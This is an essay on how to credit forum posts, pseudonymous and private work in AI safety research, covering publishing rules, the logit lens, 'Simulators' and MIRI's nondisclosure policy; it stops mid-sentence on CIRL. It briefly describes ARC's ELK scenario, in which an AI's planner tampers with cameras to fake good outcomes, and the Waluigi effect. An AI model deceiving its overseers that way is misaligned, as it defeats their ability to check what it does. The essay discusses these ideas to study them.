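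Critics can fairly reply that nobody has checked most posts, and that a citation lends authority to whatever it points to. This is a strong objection to using a post as evidence, but a poor reason to withhold credit for the idea. If Tomasz reports that a model defends its own answers 80% of the time, a careful author should repeat the experiment before relying on the number. The university group can still acknowledge that Tomasz devised the rival test, and one clause is enough to make clear that it isn't vouching for the results. Authors who refuse to cite anything unreviewed would also have to stop citing most new preprints. In the safety case, 26 of the 53 references point to arXiv, although some of those papers have since passed review elsewhere.

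The problem that forum posts can change after they are cited is harder to answer. Buhl and colleagues record that they read each of the forum posts on 6 May 2025, which is good practice, but readers can't recover the wording from a date if the author later edits the post. The citing author also has to save a snapshot. Nobody needs to do that for an arXiv preprint, so a preprint is the better source in this respect.

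Some authors may also worry that citing a forum post will make reviewers think less of their paper. ICLR's guide for reviewers gives them some reason to worry. Its sample of a good review criticises a submission for relying on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected, and concludes "that is not work to build upon". An unreviewed post might fare worse. But the reviewer objected because earlier referees had found serious problems in the work, not just because of where it appeared. None of the four conferences forbids citing a post or tells reviewers to penalise it, though whether reviewers do so anyway is unknown. An author who is worried about this can cite the post for the idea and a reviewed paper for the evidence.

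Finally, no one can read everything on the forums, let alone every comment, so it would be absurd to require authors to find Ines's suggestion before publishing. ACL's policy sensibly separates the work that authors know about from the work they might have found. But this rewards people for not looking. A team that searches LessWrong and finds an earlier version of its idea has to cite it and may look less original, while a team that never searches can say it didn't know. That excuse was reasonable when searching the forums meant days of reading, but it gets weaker as AI tools make the search quicker.

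## Turning a post into a paper

Authors who don't want to wait for strangers to find and cite their posts can write the paper themselves. Jan Brauner, an AI researcher, urged them to do so in an August 2022 LessWrong post called "Your posts should be on arXiv". Brauner thought that many research posts, though not most posts overall, would fit in on arXiv, and that an author could sometimes submit one in under an hour. David Holmes, who replied to the post and had 28 papers on arXiv, usually needed less than fifteen minutes to submit one. Other commenters had put in weeks of work, and arXiv had rejected submissions from some of them.

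### Post first or submit first

Suppose Tomasz, who described the rival test on LessWrong in June, had planned to publish both a post and a paper. Posting first gave him a public date immediately and let him collect comments before he wrote the paper.

Comments can greatly improve a paper. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post about the different forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. David Manheim, who had written about the law on another blog, disagreed with parts of the post and pushed to turn it into a paper. Manheim estimated that the comments and discussion took about fifty hours. Extending the post to cover the disagreements, drawing diagrams and polishing the text took several people another hundred. Manheim is the paper's first author, although Garrabrant wrote the post. An author who lets a colleague lead the work of turning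 a post into a paper should therefore settle the order of names early.

The danger of posting first is the delay before the paper. Issa Rice, another forum author, logged 89 hours turning one post into a paper. If Tomasz posted in mid-June and could spare eight hours a week, the same job would take him about eleven weeks, until the start of September. The university group's preprint came out in September. His post would still be the earliest version, but readers who knew only the arXiv papers would think the two teams had worked at the same time.

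He could instead have delayed the post and released it on the same day as the preprint. Readers of either version could then have found the other, but he would have given up nearly three months of priority, and comments on the post would have come too late for the first version of the paper.

Submitting to a conference before publishing anything is riskier, because at most conferences nobody outside the review process sees the paper until the decision. ICLR is an exception. It posts submissions publicly and reveals the authors' names at the end of review, whether or not it accepts the paper. Tomasz would get a dated public record, but a rejection would be public too.

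He also has to decide whether a preprint is enough. Brauner thought a conference paper would bring more readers and citations than a preprint alone, but would take significant extra work. Some conference rules are also awkward for outsiders. NeurIPS requires every author to have an up-to-date profile listing their publications and affiliations, and may reject a paper unread if one is missing. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows an author only one paper on which nobody in the team qualifies as a reviewer, so a group of newcomers from LessWrong could submit only one paper together.

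### Posting while a paper is under review

Most machine learning conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. A public post under the author's name makes anonymity harder to maintain, and conferences differ in how much they tolerate such posts.

ICLR rejects any paper whose text reveals who wrote it, but it allows authors to have related papers on arXiv as long as they cite them in the third person. Tomasz would have to write "Tomasz proposed the rival test" rather than "we proposed it in an earlier post". The rule mentions only arXiv papers, though there is no obvious reason to treat a forum post differently. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, also lets authors post to arXiv but tells them not to cite the arXiv version in the submission, so the citation ICLR requires could break the rules there.

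Until 2024, ACL barred authors from posting or advertising a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until the end of review. Authors may now post and discuss their preprints at any time. To compensate, ACL Rolling Review gives priority to reviews by people who don't know who wrote the paper.

AISTATS still strongly discourages authors from advertising a preprint on social media or in the press while it is under review. It is hard to say whether a LessWrong post counts as advertising, since a full write-up is a piece of research but a short post announcing a new paper is plainly an advertisement. Authors can avoid the question by posting months before they submit.

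These rules can't make a well-known post anonymous. A reviewer who reads the Alignment Forum would recognise the rival test immediately, and one who doesn't could find Tomasz by searching for the name. ICLR has run a separate track that reviews blog posts. Its organisers acknowledged this problem in *A more open process*, but argued that reviewing a post already on a public website is no less blind than reviewing a paper on arXiv, which machine learning reviewers do constantly. They suggested that authors who wanted complete anonymity could open new accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the posts. For a suitable post, a track like this offers peer review without the work of turning it into a conventional paper.

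### What arXiv accepts

Since 21 January 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, even if they have a university address. Brauner's advice that newcomers submit from an academic email address, which was often enough to avoid needing an endorsement, is therefore out of date. arXiv still endorses some people automatically. In mathematics, as *Math Endorsement* explains, they need both an institutional address and claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted.

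Tomasz has neither, so he would have to find an endorser. arXiv suggests looking among people whose papers the new one cites. Endorsers should know the person or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject area, but they don't have to judge whether it is correct. An independent author with friends in the field can probably find an endorser. It is harder for somebody whose only contacts are other forum users who have never published.

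The paper then goes to a volunteer moderator. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and "very short work" as content that arXiv typically doesn't accept. All three are common on LessWrong. arXiv does accept comments on other arXiv papers, even if the comments aren't complete papers, so a forum author whose post criticises an arXiv preprint might be able to submit the post as a comment.

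arXiv can reject good research too. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum wrote a post about grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and sent it to arXiv, which rejected it as a "blog post". Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, reported that the arXiv moderator Thomas Dietterich had seemed to like the analysis, and blamed the formatting. Nanda was paying somebody about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, and he submitted the new version. arXiv rejected that as well, without explanation, so formatting was probably not the whole problem. A fuller paper on the work, with more authors, appeared on arXiv in January 2023.

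Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). They were never an official content type, as The Decoder reported, but moderators used to accept them at their discretion. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, so Tomasz's experiment would be fine, but it is more of a problem for conceptual essays. Brauner's examples of suitable posts included Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", which a moderator today might well call a position paper.

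Such work has to pass peer review before it can be posted to arXiv. But the Alignment Journal only considers papers that already have a preprint, so a survey submitted there would need a preprint hosted somewhere else. Stanford Digital Repository offers to host such papers and give them DOIs, but only for Stanford authors. Everyone else can use an open repository such as Zenodo.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that rejected papers count towards it. An author who made the same two attempts as Nanda in one month could not submit another paper until the next month.

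The cap also makes an old proposal less practical. Several people who replied to Brauner wanted somebody to convert the forums' best posts into papers in bulk, so that the authors wouldn't have to learn how. But one account can now submit only two papers a month, and arXiv tells endorsers to support only people who are submitting their own work. An editor could still prepare the files if each author submitted them.

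### What one conversion cost

The work of turning a post into a paper is best documented for Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason. Manheim pushed for an arXiv version and helped write it. In a comment on Brauner's post, Manheim guessed that Rice had spent at most 50 hours on the post and that the paper had taken perhaps 100 more.

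Rice replied with better figures. Writing the post had taken maybe less than 20 hours, although most of the reading and thinking had happened during a larger project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR). Rice had logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim then estimated spending a further 20 to 60 hours, and was surprised that the total was probably closer to 150.

Those figures add up to between 109 and 149 hours for the conversion, so Manheim's 150 is the top of the range unless it includes the original writing. Only Rice's 89 hours were logged. Even 109 hours is more than five times what Rice remembered spending on writing the post.

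Manheim thought much of this work (the extra writing, figures and citations) had improved the paper. He thought that making the prose more scholarly and struggling with LaTeX's margins and drawing tools had added nothing of substance. Neither of them broke down the 89 hours by task, so it's unclear how much time a better tool would have saved.

Other conversions cost very different amounts.

| Work | Source of the figures | The original | The conversion |
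|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations post | Rice and Manheim | Maybe under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20–60 estimated by Manheim |
| Goodhart's law post | Manheim | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| MTAIR report | Manheim | At least 1,000 hours for the whole project, probably nearer 3,000 | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 |
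| Grokking post | Nanda | Not given | About $200 for LaTeX, then rejected |

The MTAIR report took little work to convert because its authors left the diagrams as screenshots and didn't use LaTeX. The Goodhart and agent foundations papers took more work, partly because their authors were still developing the arguments. That part of the work is research and would have been worth doing for a second forum post.

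Hendrycks suggested that a post which took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The agent foundations paper took far less time than that, even including its conversion from a post, unless one counts the earlier reading. arXiv accepted it anyway. The rule makes more sense as a warning to people who like to write up half-formed thoughts. Manheim regretted putting a paper about "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv after learning that Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. arXiv's moderators had not caught this, and arXiv rarely removes a paper once it is public.

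### What AI writing tools have changed

Nobody seems to have timed turning a post into a paper with and without AI tools. The indirect evidence is that people are producing many more papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and attributed this partly to AI tools making parts of research faster. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the new author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every field on arXiv and don't distinguish rewritten posts from new research.

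Current AI models are good at fixing margins and drawing diagrams in LaTeX, the tasks Manheim found least worthwhile. Rice would very likely need fewer than 89 hours today. But the same tools also make posts quicker to write, so the time a paper takes relative to a post may not have fallen. Avasthi, for example, wrote the complaint about arXiv's cap by ranting to Anthropic's Claude, having it organise the grievances, and then arguing with the draft.

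Citations are the riskiest part of a paper to leave to a language model. In 2026 arXiv began suspending authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of AI output that they hadn't checked. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example. Dietterich explained in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* that after the suspension, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. A forum author who doesn't check a model's bibliography could therefore lose the easiest route to a citable paper. The Next Web noted that the rule won't catch fluent papers with plausible but false claims. As a result, arXiv's readers may become more suspicious of unfamiliar authors, including careful ones.

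### Whether the paper is worth writing

Brauner's main argument for putting work on arXiv was that more people would read it. Papers on arXiv appear in Google Scholar, unlike many forum posts, and they accumulate citations that persuade more people to read them. A former research consultant replied that when summarizing evidence for governments and companies, they had almost always left out anything that wasn't listed in Google Scholar or a publication database.

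Brauner was less sure that a preprint gives an author a firmer claim to the idea, but worried that somebody could build a little on a forum post and then take credit for the whole thing. The conference rules on prior work give this some support, since NeurIPS treats arXiv papers the same as published ones but doesn't mention forum posts. Someone could still take an idea from a preprint, but they would have less excuse for not crediting it.

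The evidence on citations is thin. Manheim reported that the Goodhart paper received seven citations in its first year and fifty more by August 2022. Google had indexed no citations of the agent foundations paper or the MTAIR report, though both were much newer. Nobody can say how many citations the posts would have received on their own.

The argument resumed in March 2023, when David Krueger, a machine learning academic, wrote a LessWrong post headed "Publish or Perish". Krueger had been urging safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues, and they had answered that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach. Krueger replied that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Krueger also suggested that funders should require grantees to produce work that outsiders could read and assess, and suspected,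 "cynically", that staying out of the literature protected researchers from competition, because newcomers had to talk to them. Others found this suspicion implausible, since anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the best case against Krueger. Byrnes thought that for some projects, getting results into a conference could cut the time left for research and for explaining it to colleagues by half or more, and that a post written without jargon would take far less time and have a similar chance of reaching machine learning researchers. In two years of full-time work, Byrnes had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, but had got to know neuroscientists by reading their papers closely and emailing them. Some of them said Byrnes might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to read the paper in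 detail.

Another commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, thought the forums were better than journals because experts discuss a post publicly within days, but discuss a journal article slowly and in private. This is true of posts that attract experts, but many posts don't. Several commenters with experience in machine learning found LessWrong research harder to follow than papers. One had shown posts to people in the field, who said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason they hadn't.

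Manheim replied to Byrnes in the comments that publication mostly benefits other people, so researchers who weigh only their own gains and losses will publish too little. Manheim added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that somebody else had already done the work. Manheim also thought that Byrnes was unusually good at approaching strangers, and that most forum authors would find it easier to be taken seriously if they wrote a paper. This seems right for people at the start of their careers, but less convincing for an established researcher whose emails get answered.

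Krueger's opponents mostly objected to conferences. Byrnes thought an arXiv preprint was sometimes a great choice because it skipped peer review, and Manheim recommended starting with one for much the same reason. For an experiment like Tomasz's, which already has a method and results, posting first and following quickly with a preprint gets most of the benefit with tolerable effort. Byrnes later tried to turn a long series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, into an arXiv preprint, and hired somebody to do the conversion. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason, so Byrnes put it on OSF, a free research repository.

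## Credit for authors who write under pseudonyms

Byrnes could put the same name on the preprint as on the posts. Many forum authors don't have that option, because they write under a pseudonym and would rather not connect it to their legal name.

Suppose Ines had posted her March comment under the handle "quietloop". The date would still prove that quietloop had the idea first. Tomasz could thank quietloop, and the university group could list quietloop in its references like any other author. A stable pseudonym also lets readers follow one person's work for years, which they can't do with anonymous remarks. But Ines would find the credit hard to use. To mention the rival test in a job application, she would have to tell the employer that she is quietloop and prove it, perhaps by sending a message from the account. The employer could then read everything else she had posted as quietloop.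 If she showed the citation on a public author profile, she would reveal to everyone that she is quietloop.

### The logit lens

Researchers can cite an idea even if its author used a pseudonym. On 31 August 2020, nostalgebraist described the logit lens in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* as an observation they had "not seen made elsewhere".

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by passing a list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and a list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. nostalgebraist applied this last step to the numbers from the middle layers and found that the results often made sense and looked like rough guesses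 that the later layers improved. In one test, GPT-2 was given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as far as "model with 175", where the next word is "billion". Some earlier layers produced high scores for "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma.

Most later papers cite the post as they would any other source. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) and *What do your logits know?* (2026) credit nostalgebraist and give the year 2020. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) does too, but capitalises the name as if it were a surname. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internal workings of models, also cites nostalgebraist by name. Its chart of methods shows formally published work in orange and unreviewed work in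 green, which is a neat way to credit informal sources without implying they were refereed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is less careful. Its section on the logit lens credits a blog post in a footnote with a web address but no author, so readers have to follow the link to learn whose idea it was.

There seems to be no reliable count of papers that cite the post. A search for the author's name would miss that footnote, and some papers cite a follow-up that nostalgebraist released in 2021. The forum's own record is easier to use, because the post's page lists the more than 60 forum posts and comments that link to it, the latest from July 2026. Few hiring committees would count those, though.

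### How later work refined it

nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the method worked badly on a family of models called GPT-Neo, and tried to fix it by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credited nostalgebraist with both the finding and the fix, but judged the fix only partly successful. They found similar trouble in other models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one, and it did so in more than half the layers.

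One cause is that different layers can represent the same thing differently, so a matrix meant for the last layer may decode an earlier one incorrectly. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found its predictions more accurate and less biased than the logit lens's. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calling it "a principled refinement of the logit lens".

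In the table, h is the list of numbers at some layer, "norm" rescales the list, and W is the model's final matrix.

| Method | Calculation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | W · norm(h) | Nothing |
| Tuned lens (2023) | W · norm(Ah + b) | A and b, trained for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | W · norm(Jh) | J, the average effect of small changes at that layer on the last layer, measured over 1,000 prompts |

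Both newer methods keep nostalgebraist's final step and the word "lens", so it is easy to see that they build on the earlier work. Authors still remember the original, partly because it is still useful. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) credits nostalgebraist and finds that the plain logit lens, despite its known flaw, predicts well where researchers can change a model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the Anthropic paper's core claims on another model. According to the reviewer, the Anthropic paper claims that both lenses work and that the Jacobian lens works better.

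Academics have also criticised the logit lens, but they object to the method rather than its pseudonymous author. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) cite nostalgebraist beside two academic papers and note that researchers use the method widely, then cite critics who think it gives a largely incomplete account of what causes a model's output.

### "Simulators" and the *Nature* paper

On 2 September 2022 an author called Janus posted "Simulators" on LessWrong. Earlier writers on AI safety had imagined several kinds of advanced AI, such as an "oracle" that answers questions. As Scott Alexander explained in *Janus' Simulators*, Janus argued that a language model is instead a simulator, which can produce any number of characters, or "simulacra", without being any of them.

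Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds published a paper in *Nature* in 2023 that built on this view. Its May 2023 preprint, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, cites "Janus, 2022" twice for central ideas, once for the idea that a chatbot is a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, and once for the idea that the underlying model is a simulator that can generate endless simulacra. The reference gives the pseudonym, title, forum, exact date and web address, so it is more useful than Roytburg and Miller's entry for Ngo, which named the forum as the author. In *Large Language Models*, an overview on a university web page, Shanahan adds that the role-play idea "draws heavily on" the post, a clearer acknowledgement than most forum authors get.

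The preprint also cites a March 2023 post by Cleo Nardo, who also wrote "The Waluigi Effect", a LessWrong post which argued that training a chatbot to have some trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Shanahan and colleagues list the cited post under C for Cleo, although they list ordinary papers by the author's surname, so they evidently treated the whole name as a handle. A reader can't tell from such an entry whether the name is a pseudonym. "Gwern Branwen" is a pseudonym, but it looks like any other author's name, and the citation tags on gwern.net present it to Google Scholar that way. A two-part pseudonym probably causes databases less trouble than a single lower-case word.

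Papers can still cite a later source instead of the original. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) cites Shanahan and colleagues when it introduces the "simulacra and simulator framing", and doesn't mention Janus there. This is only one passage, and the pseudonym may have had nothing to do with it. Many authors would rather cite a short article in *Nature* than a very long forum post, whoever wrote the post. No famous paper presented the logit lens method as its own starting point, so authors had no similar alternative to cite.

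### What arXiv, ORCID and the conferences require

Pseudonymous authors have a harder time publishing a formal paper. arXiv's *Policies for Format Requirements* rules out anonymous submissions, and *Author Registration* requires new users to give their name and institution. According to *Identity and Affiliation*, arXiv may suspend people immediately and permanently if they misrepresent their identity "for any reason". None of these rules mentions pseudonyms. Somebody who has written as nostalgebraist for years could argue that using the name doesn't misrepresent their identity, but they would risk losing their account if arXiv disagreed. arXiv also allows only one account per person, so a researcher who already publishes there under a legal name can't open a second account for a pseudonym.

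An author can later reveal that a pseudonym is theirs, but this won't update old citations. arXiv will change an author's name on their own papers, but can't change it in other people's reference lists.

The researcher register ORCID is more flexible. It asks for a given name "or the name you most commonly go by" and doesn't require a family name. Users can add a "published name", which appears at the top of the record, and any number of other names, each with its own visibility setting. ORCID's *Terms and Conditions of Use* let people hide their names from the public, but forbid them to misrepresent who they are. Ines could apparently list "quietloop" as another name and show it only to organisations she trusts, such as a university considering her for a job. She would still have to prove that she controlled the LessWrong account, because ORCID takes no responsibility for the accuracy of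 its records.

NeurIPS requires author profiles that would identify most people to the organisers. It is unclear whether NeurIPS or ICLR would print a pseudonym on a paper if the organisers privately knew who the author was. The Alignment Journal would not, because it requires real names.

Under anonymous review, an author's own post can count against them. Suppose Ines wrote a paper about her idea under her legal name. ICLR's rules for related work would require her to cite quietloop in the third person, and a referee might complain that quietloop had already had the idea. If she left the citation out, a referee who recognised the comment might suspect plagiarism. Either way, she would probably have to tell the senior reviewer in charge of the paper that she was quietloop.

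AfricArXiv, a preprint server for African research, lets authors use a pseudonym if they face credible personal danger and confidentially give the server their legal identity. Its *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk* covers exceptional cases such as conflict and displacement, so an author who only wanted privacy wouldn't qualify.

### Whether a pseudonym is worth the cost

People have ordinary reasons to use a pseudonym. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged under part of his full name, took down an earlier blog in June 2020 because *The New York Times* planned to print the full name. Employers' restrictions are another reason. William Gosset published a famous statistical test in 1908 as "Student" because the Guinness brewery, where he worked, restricted what its staff could publish. Statisticians still call it Student's t-test, but they know who Student was, so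 credit can eventually reach the right person. A lab employee today might be tempted to use a pseudonym to avoid the company's clearance process, though this could well breach an employment contract.

Some authors also want readers to judge a post only by its content. A new handle makes this possible, much as anonymous review does for papers, but less so as the handle becomes known. The Matthew effect, by which well-known authors get more credit for similar work, then applies to the pseudonym too. In November 2021, a post by nostalgebraist about the limits of larger language models earned 260 points on LessWrong, and some of those votes presumably came from people who recognised the name.

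Readers can hold a pseudonymous author at least partly to account, despite the usual objection that nobody can. Somebody who has spent years building a reputation under a pseudonym has good reason to protect it. After nostalgebraist posted the logit lens, a commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that one of the post's measures doesn't behave like a distance. nostalgebraist added a section that admitted the original picture was misleading, included new plots that Gurkenglas and another user had suggested, and thanked them both by handle. The post also came with code that anyone could run, so readers could check the results themselves.

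Accountability is a bigger problem when readers can't check the work. If Ines, writing as quietloop, made up interviews with fifty lab employees, nothing would stop Ines from abandoning the handle and starting again under another. arXiv's one-year suspensions for unchecked AI text would do little to deter people who could do that, so arXiv has a sensible reason to insist on knowing who its authors are.

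Pseudonyms can also hide a conflict of interest. A lab employee could attack a competitor's safety research without readers knowing where the author worked, and one person with two handles could pass for two people who agreed. Authors can disclose that they work for a competitor without giving their names, but readers would have to take their word for it unless a moderator or a well-known researcher had privately confirmed their identity. That person could also vouch for the author to an employer later, so anyone who might want credit for pseudonymous work should tell someone trustworthy early on.

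## Ideas from private documents, comments and conversations

Sometimes only a trusted colleague can confirm who had an idea. Suppose Ines had written her March suggestion in the margin of a draft Tomasz shared, or mentioned it to him over dinner, instead of posting it as a comment. She would have had the idea just as early, but nobody else could look it up, and any credit would depend on Tomasz remembering her suggestion and choosing to acknowledge it.

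Much of the discussion in alignment happens in private. Herbie Bradley, who had read LessWrong for over a decade without posting, said that reasonable discussion of AI now seemed to take place only in private Slacks, Discords and Google Docs comments. That is an exaggeration, but Transformer also described a field whose researchers often work and socialise, and sometimes live, together.

The general custom in science is to cite what readers can look up, thank people for help that readers can't look up, and offer authorship to anyone who goes on to do a substantial share of the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals to require that authors get written permission from everyone they thank, because a name in the acknowledgements can look like an endorsement. Alignment authors would do well to ask permission too, since they may be tempted to thank a famous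 researcher for a short conversation.

### Circulated drafts

A draft shared with ten colleagues leaves good but private evidence of when its ideas were written down. Google Docs records the date of each change, and the emails used to share the draft are dated too. The author could show these records to an editor or an employer, but a stranger can't check them. Even someone with a link to the document can't see its history without permission to edit.

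Someone who wants to use the main idea of a private draft should ask the author first, then cite the draft as an unpublished manuscript. Quoting it without asking would make the idea public before its author had chosen to. Authors normally thank people who comment on a draft, but if a commenter supplies the central argument, the author should at least name them where the argument appears and invite them to be a coauthor.

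In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, released its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, as a fully public Google Doc. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model might in some sense know about the tampering. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train it to tell us.

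The document gives only the month. The exact date comes from a short notice that ARC posted on LessWrong on 14 December with a link to the report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a forum page that collects posts on the topic, lists the notice with 228 points and 90 comments. The report therefore has named authors, a title, a public date and a public discussion, and anyone who uses it should cite it like any other report. Like a forum post, though, it can change after people have cited it. An online wiki saved a full copy in March 2026, but that copy can't prove what readers saw in 2021.

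*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a web page from EleutherAI, another AI research group, credits the report slightly inaccurately. It attributes the problem to "Paul Christiano and his research organization ARC", without naming the report's other two authors. This is only one example, but it fits the Matthew effect. The page also says that Christiano and ARC identified the problem, which is more than they claimed. When ARC announced the report, it described ELK as closely related to an existing problem called ontology identification, which is roughly the problem of finding the things people care about within an AI's own picture of the world. ARC thought its main contribution was a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem was hard. A clear report with a memorable name can easily get credit for a question that others had already asked.

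### Comments with their own links

Anyone can look up a forum comment, so it is much better public evidence than a comment in the margin of a draft. Authors are customarily expected to cite a forum comment that contains the idea, as they would a post, but thanks are enough for one that only corrects a mistake or suggests a clearer plot.

Some findings exist only in comments. Lawrence Chan, who was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, commented on an article by Scott Alexander about a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the center. Chan wrote that another graduate student there had run an informal survey, in which two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Anyone who wants to use that figure has to cite Chan's comment, and Chan didn't name the student who ran the survey.

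A comment may also not remain available at its original address. At least one comment that first appeared on the Alignment Forum later became visible only on LessWrong, so the LessWrong address of a Forum comment is probably safer to cite.

### Talks

A recorded or transcribed talk is as good evidence as a post, and authors should cite it with the speaker, event and date. Without a recording or transcript, the only record may be an entry in a programme. Gerlach's event page on the EA Forum, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the speaker, title and abstract for a talk by Christiano on ELK. According to the abstract, Christiano would argue that solving the problem would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, and would describe a naive training strategy. If ARC had never published its report, the abstract could show that Christiano was working on the problem, but it would be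 weak evidence of exactly what he said.

Someone who gets an idea from an unrecorded talk can ask the speaker for slides to cite, or name the speaker in the text if there are none. An audience question that changes a project's direction deserves an acknowledgement, though the speaker often doesn't know who asked it.

Some closed meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials and company employees speak frankly, but it also stops participants from crediting a researcher whose original idea they use. A researcher who plans to share such an idea should publish at least a short note first, or give the other participants permission to credit them by name.

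### Conversation

Conversation leaves the least evidence and earns the least credit. The economist Robin Hanson said in The Browser's *Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on the secrets of communication* that he loved conversation, "but we academics don't get that much credit for it". Even careful authors can do little about this. Under the American Psychological Association's widely used style guide, they mention a "personal communication" in the text but leave it out of the reference list, because readers can't retrieve it. Mathematicians sometimes list a "private communication" among their references, but this is unlikely to add to anyone's citation count.

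An author can still write "Ines suggested this test to us in March", which is more informative than listing her in the acknowledgements. If she then helps design the experiments and write the paper, she should be an author.

Two honest researchers who talk every week may each remember having an idea first, and they may really have developed it together. A short email on the evening of the conversation ("I liked your idea of showing the model its own answers, and may try it") takes a minute and gives both of them a dated record, which prevents many of these disagreements.

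### Research that MIRI kept private

Organisations can also choose to keep ideas private. On 22 November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

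Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and thought it was very hard to tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers had reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share the discussion. Soares also doubted that outsiders got much from half-formed ideas that took a long time to explain. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

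In the announcement, Soares credited Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself with the ideas behind the new research, without revealing what those ideas were. He added that Fallenstein had begun the research that preceded it about three years earlier. He also reported a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons in the same way. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

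This is a weaker claim to priority than Robert Hooke's, because Soares published nothing that anyone could compare with a later solution. Hooke had published scrambled letters that he could later unscramble as proof. If a stranger had published a solution the month after Soares's claim, the stranger would have received priority under the priority rule. MIRI could have published a cryptographic hash of its notes, a short code computed from a file. The code reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but the author can later release the file to show that it existed, unchanged, when the code was published.

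Soares was frank about the drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback, and would find it harder to recruit researchers and to persuade donors that its work was worth funding. The longer it kept a result private, the more likely it was that somebody else would waste time rediscovering it. Soares didn't list lost credit among the drawbacks, which makes sense for an institute that wanted to solve a problem more than to win recognition for it. But losing credit hurts a junior employee more if they later have to show another employer what they did there.

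MIRI's bylines complicate credit further. In a footnote, Soares explained that several colleagues had helped write the announcement and develop its ideas. He said a name at the top of a MIRI post meant that the person endorsed it, had contributed many of the ideas and had written a decent number of the words. A citation that credits only Soares therefore follows the byline but leaves out the other contributors.

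One researcher wrote in a forum comment that MIRI had agreed to exempt their research agenda from the policy. This part of the policy's history is recorded only in that comment. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy work and public outreach.

### The argument over CIRL

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper. A human and a robot both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to narrow them down from the human's behaviour.

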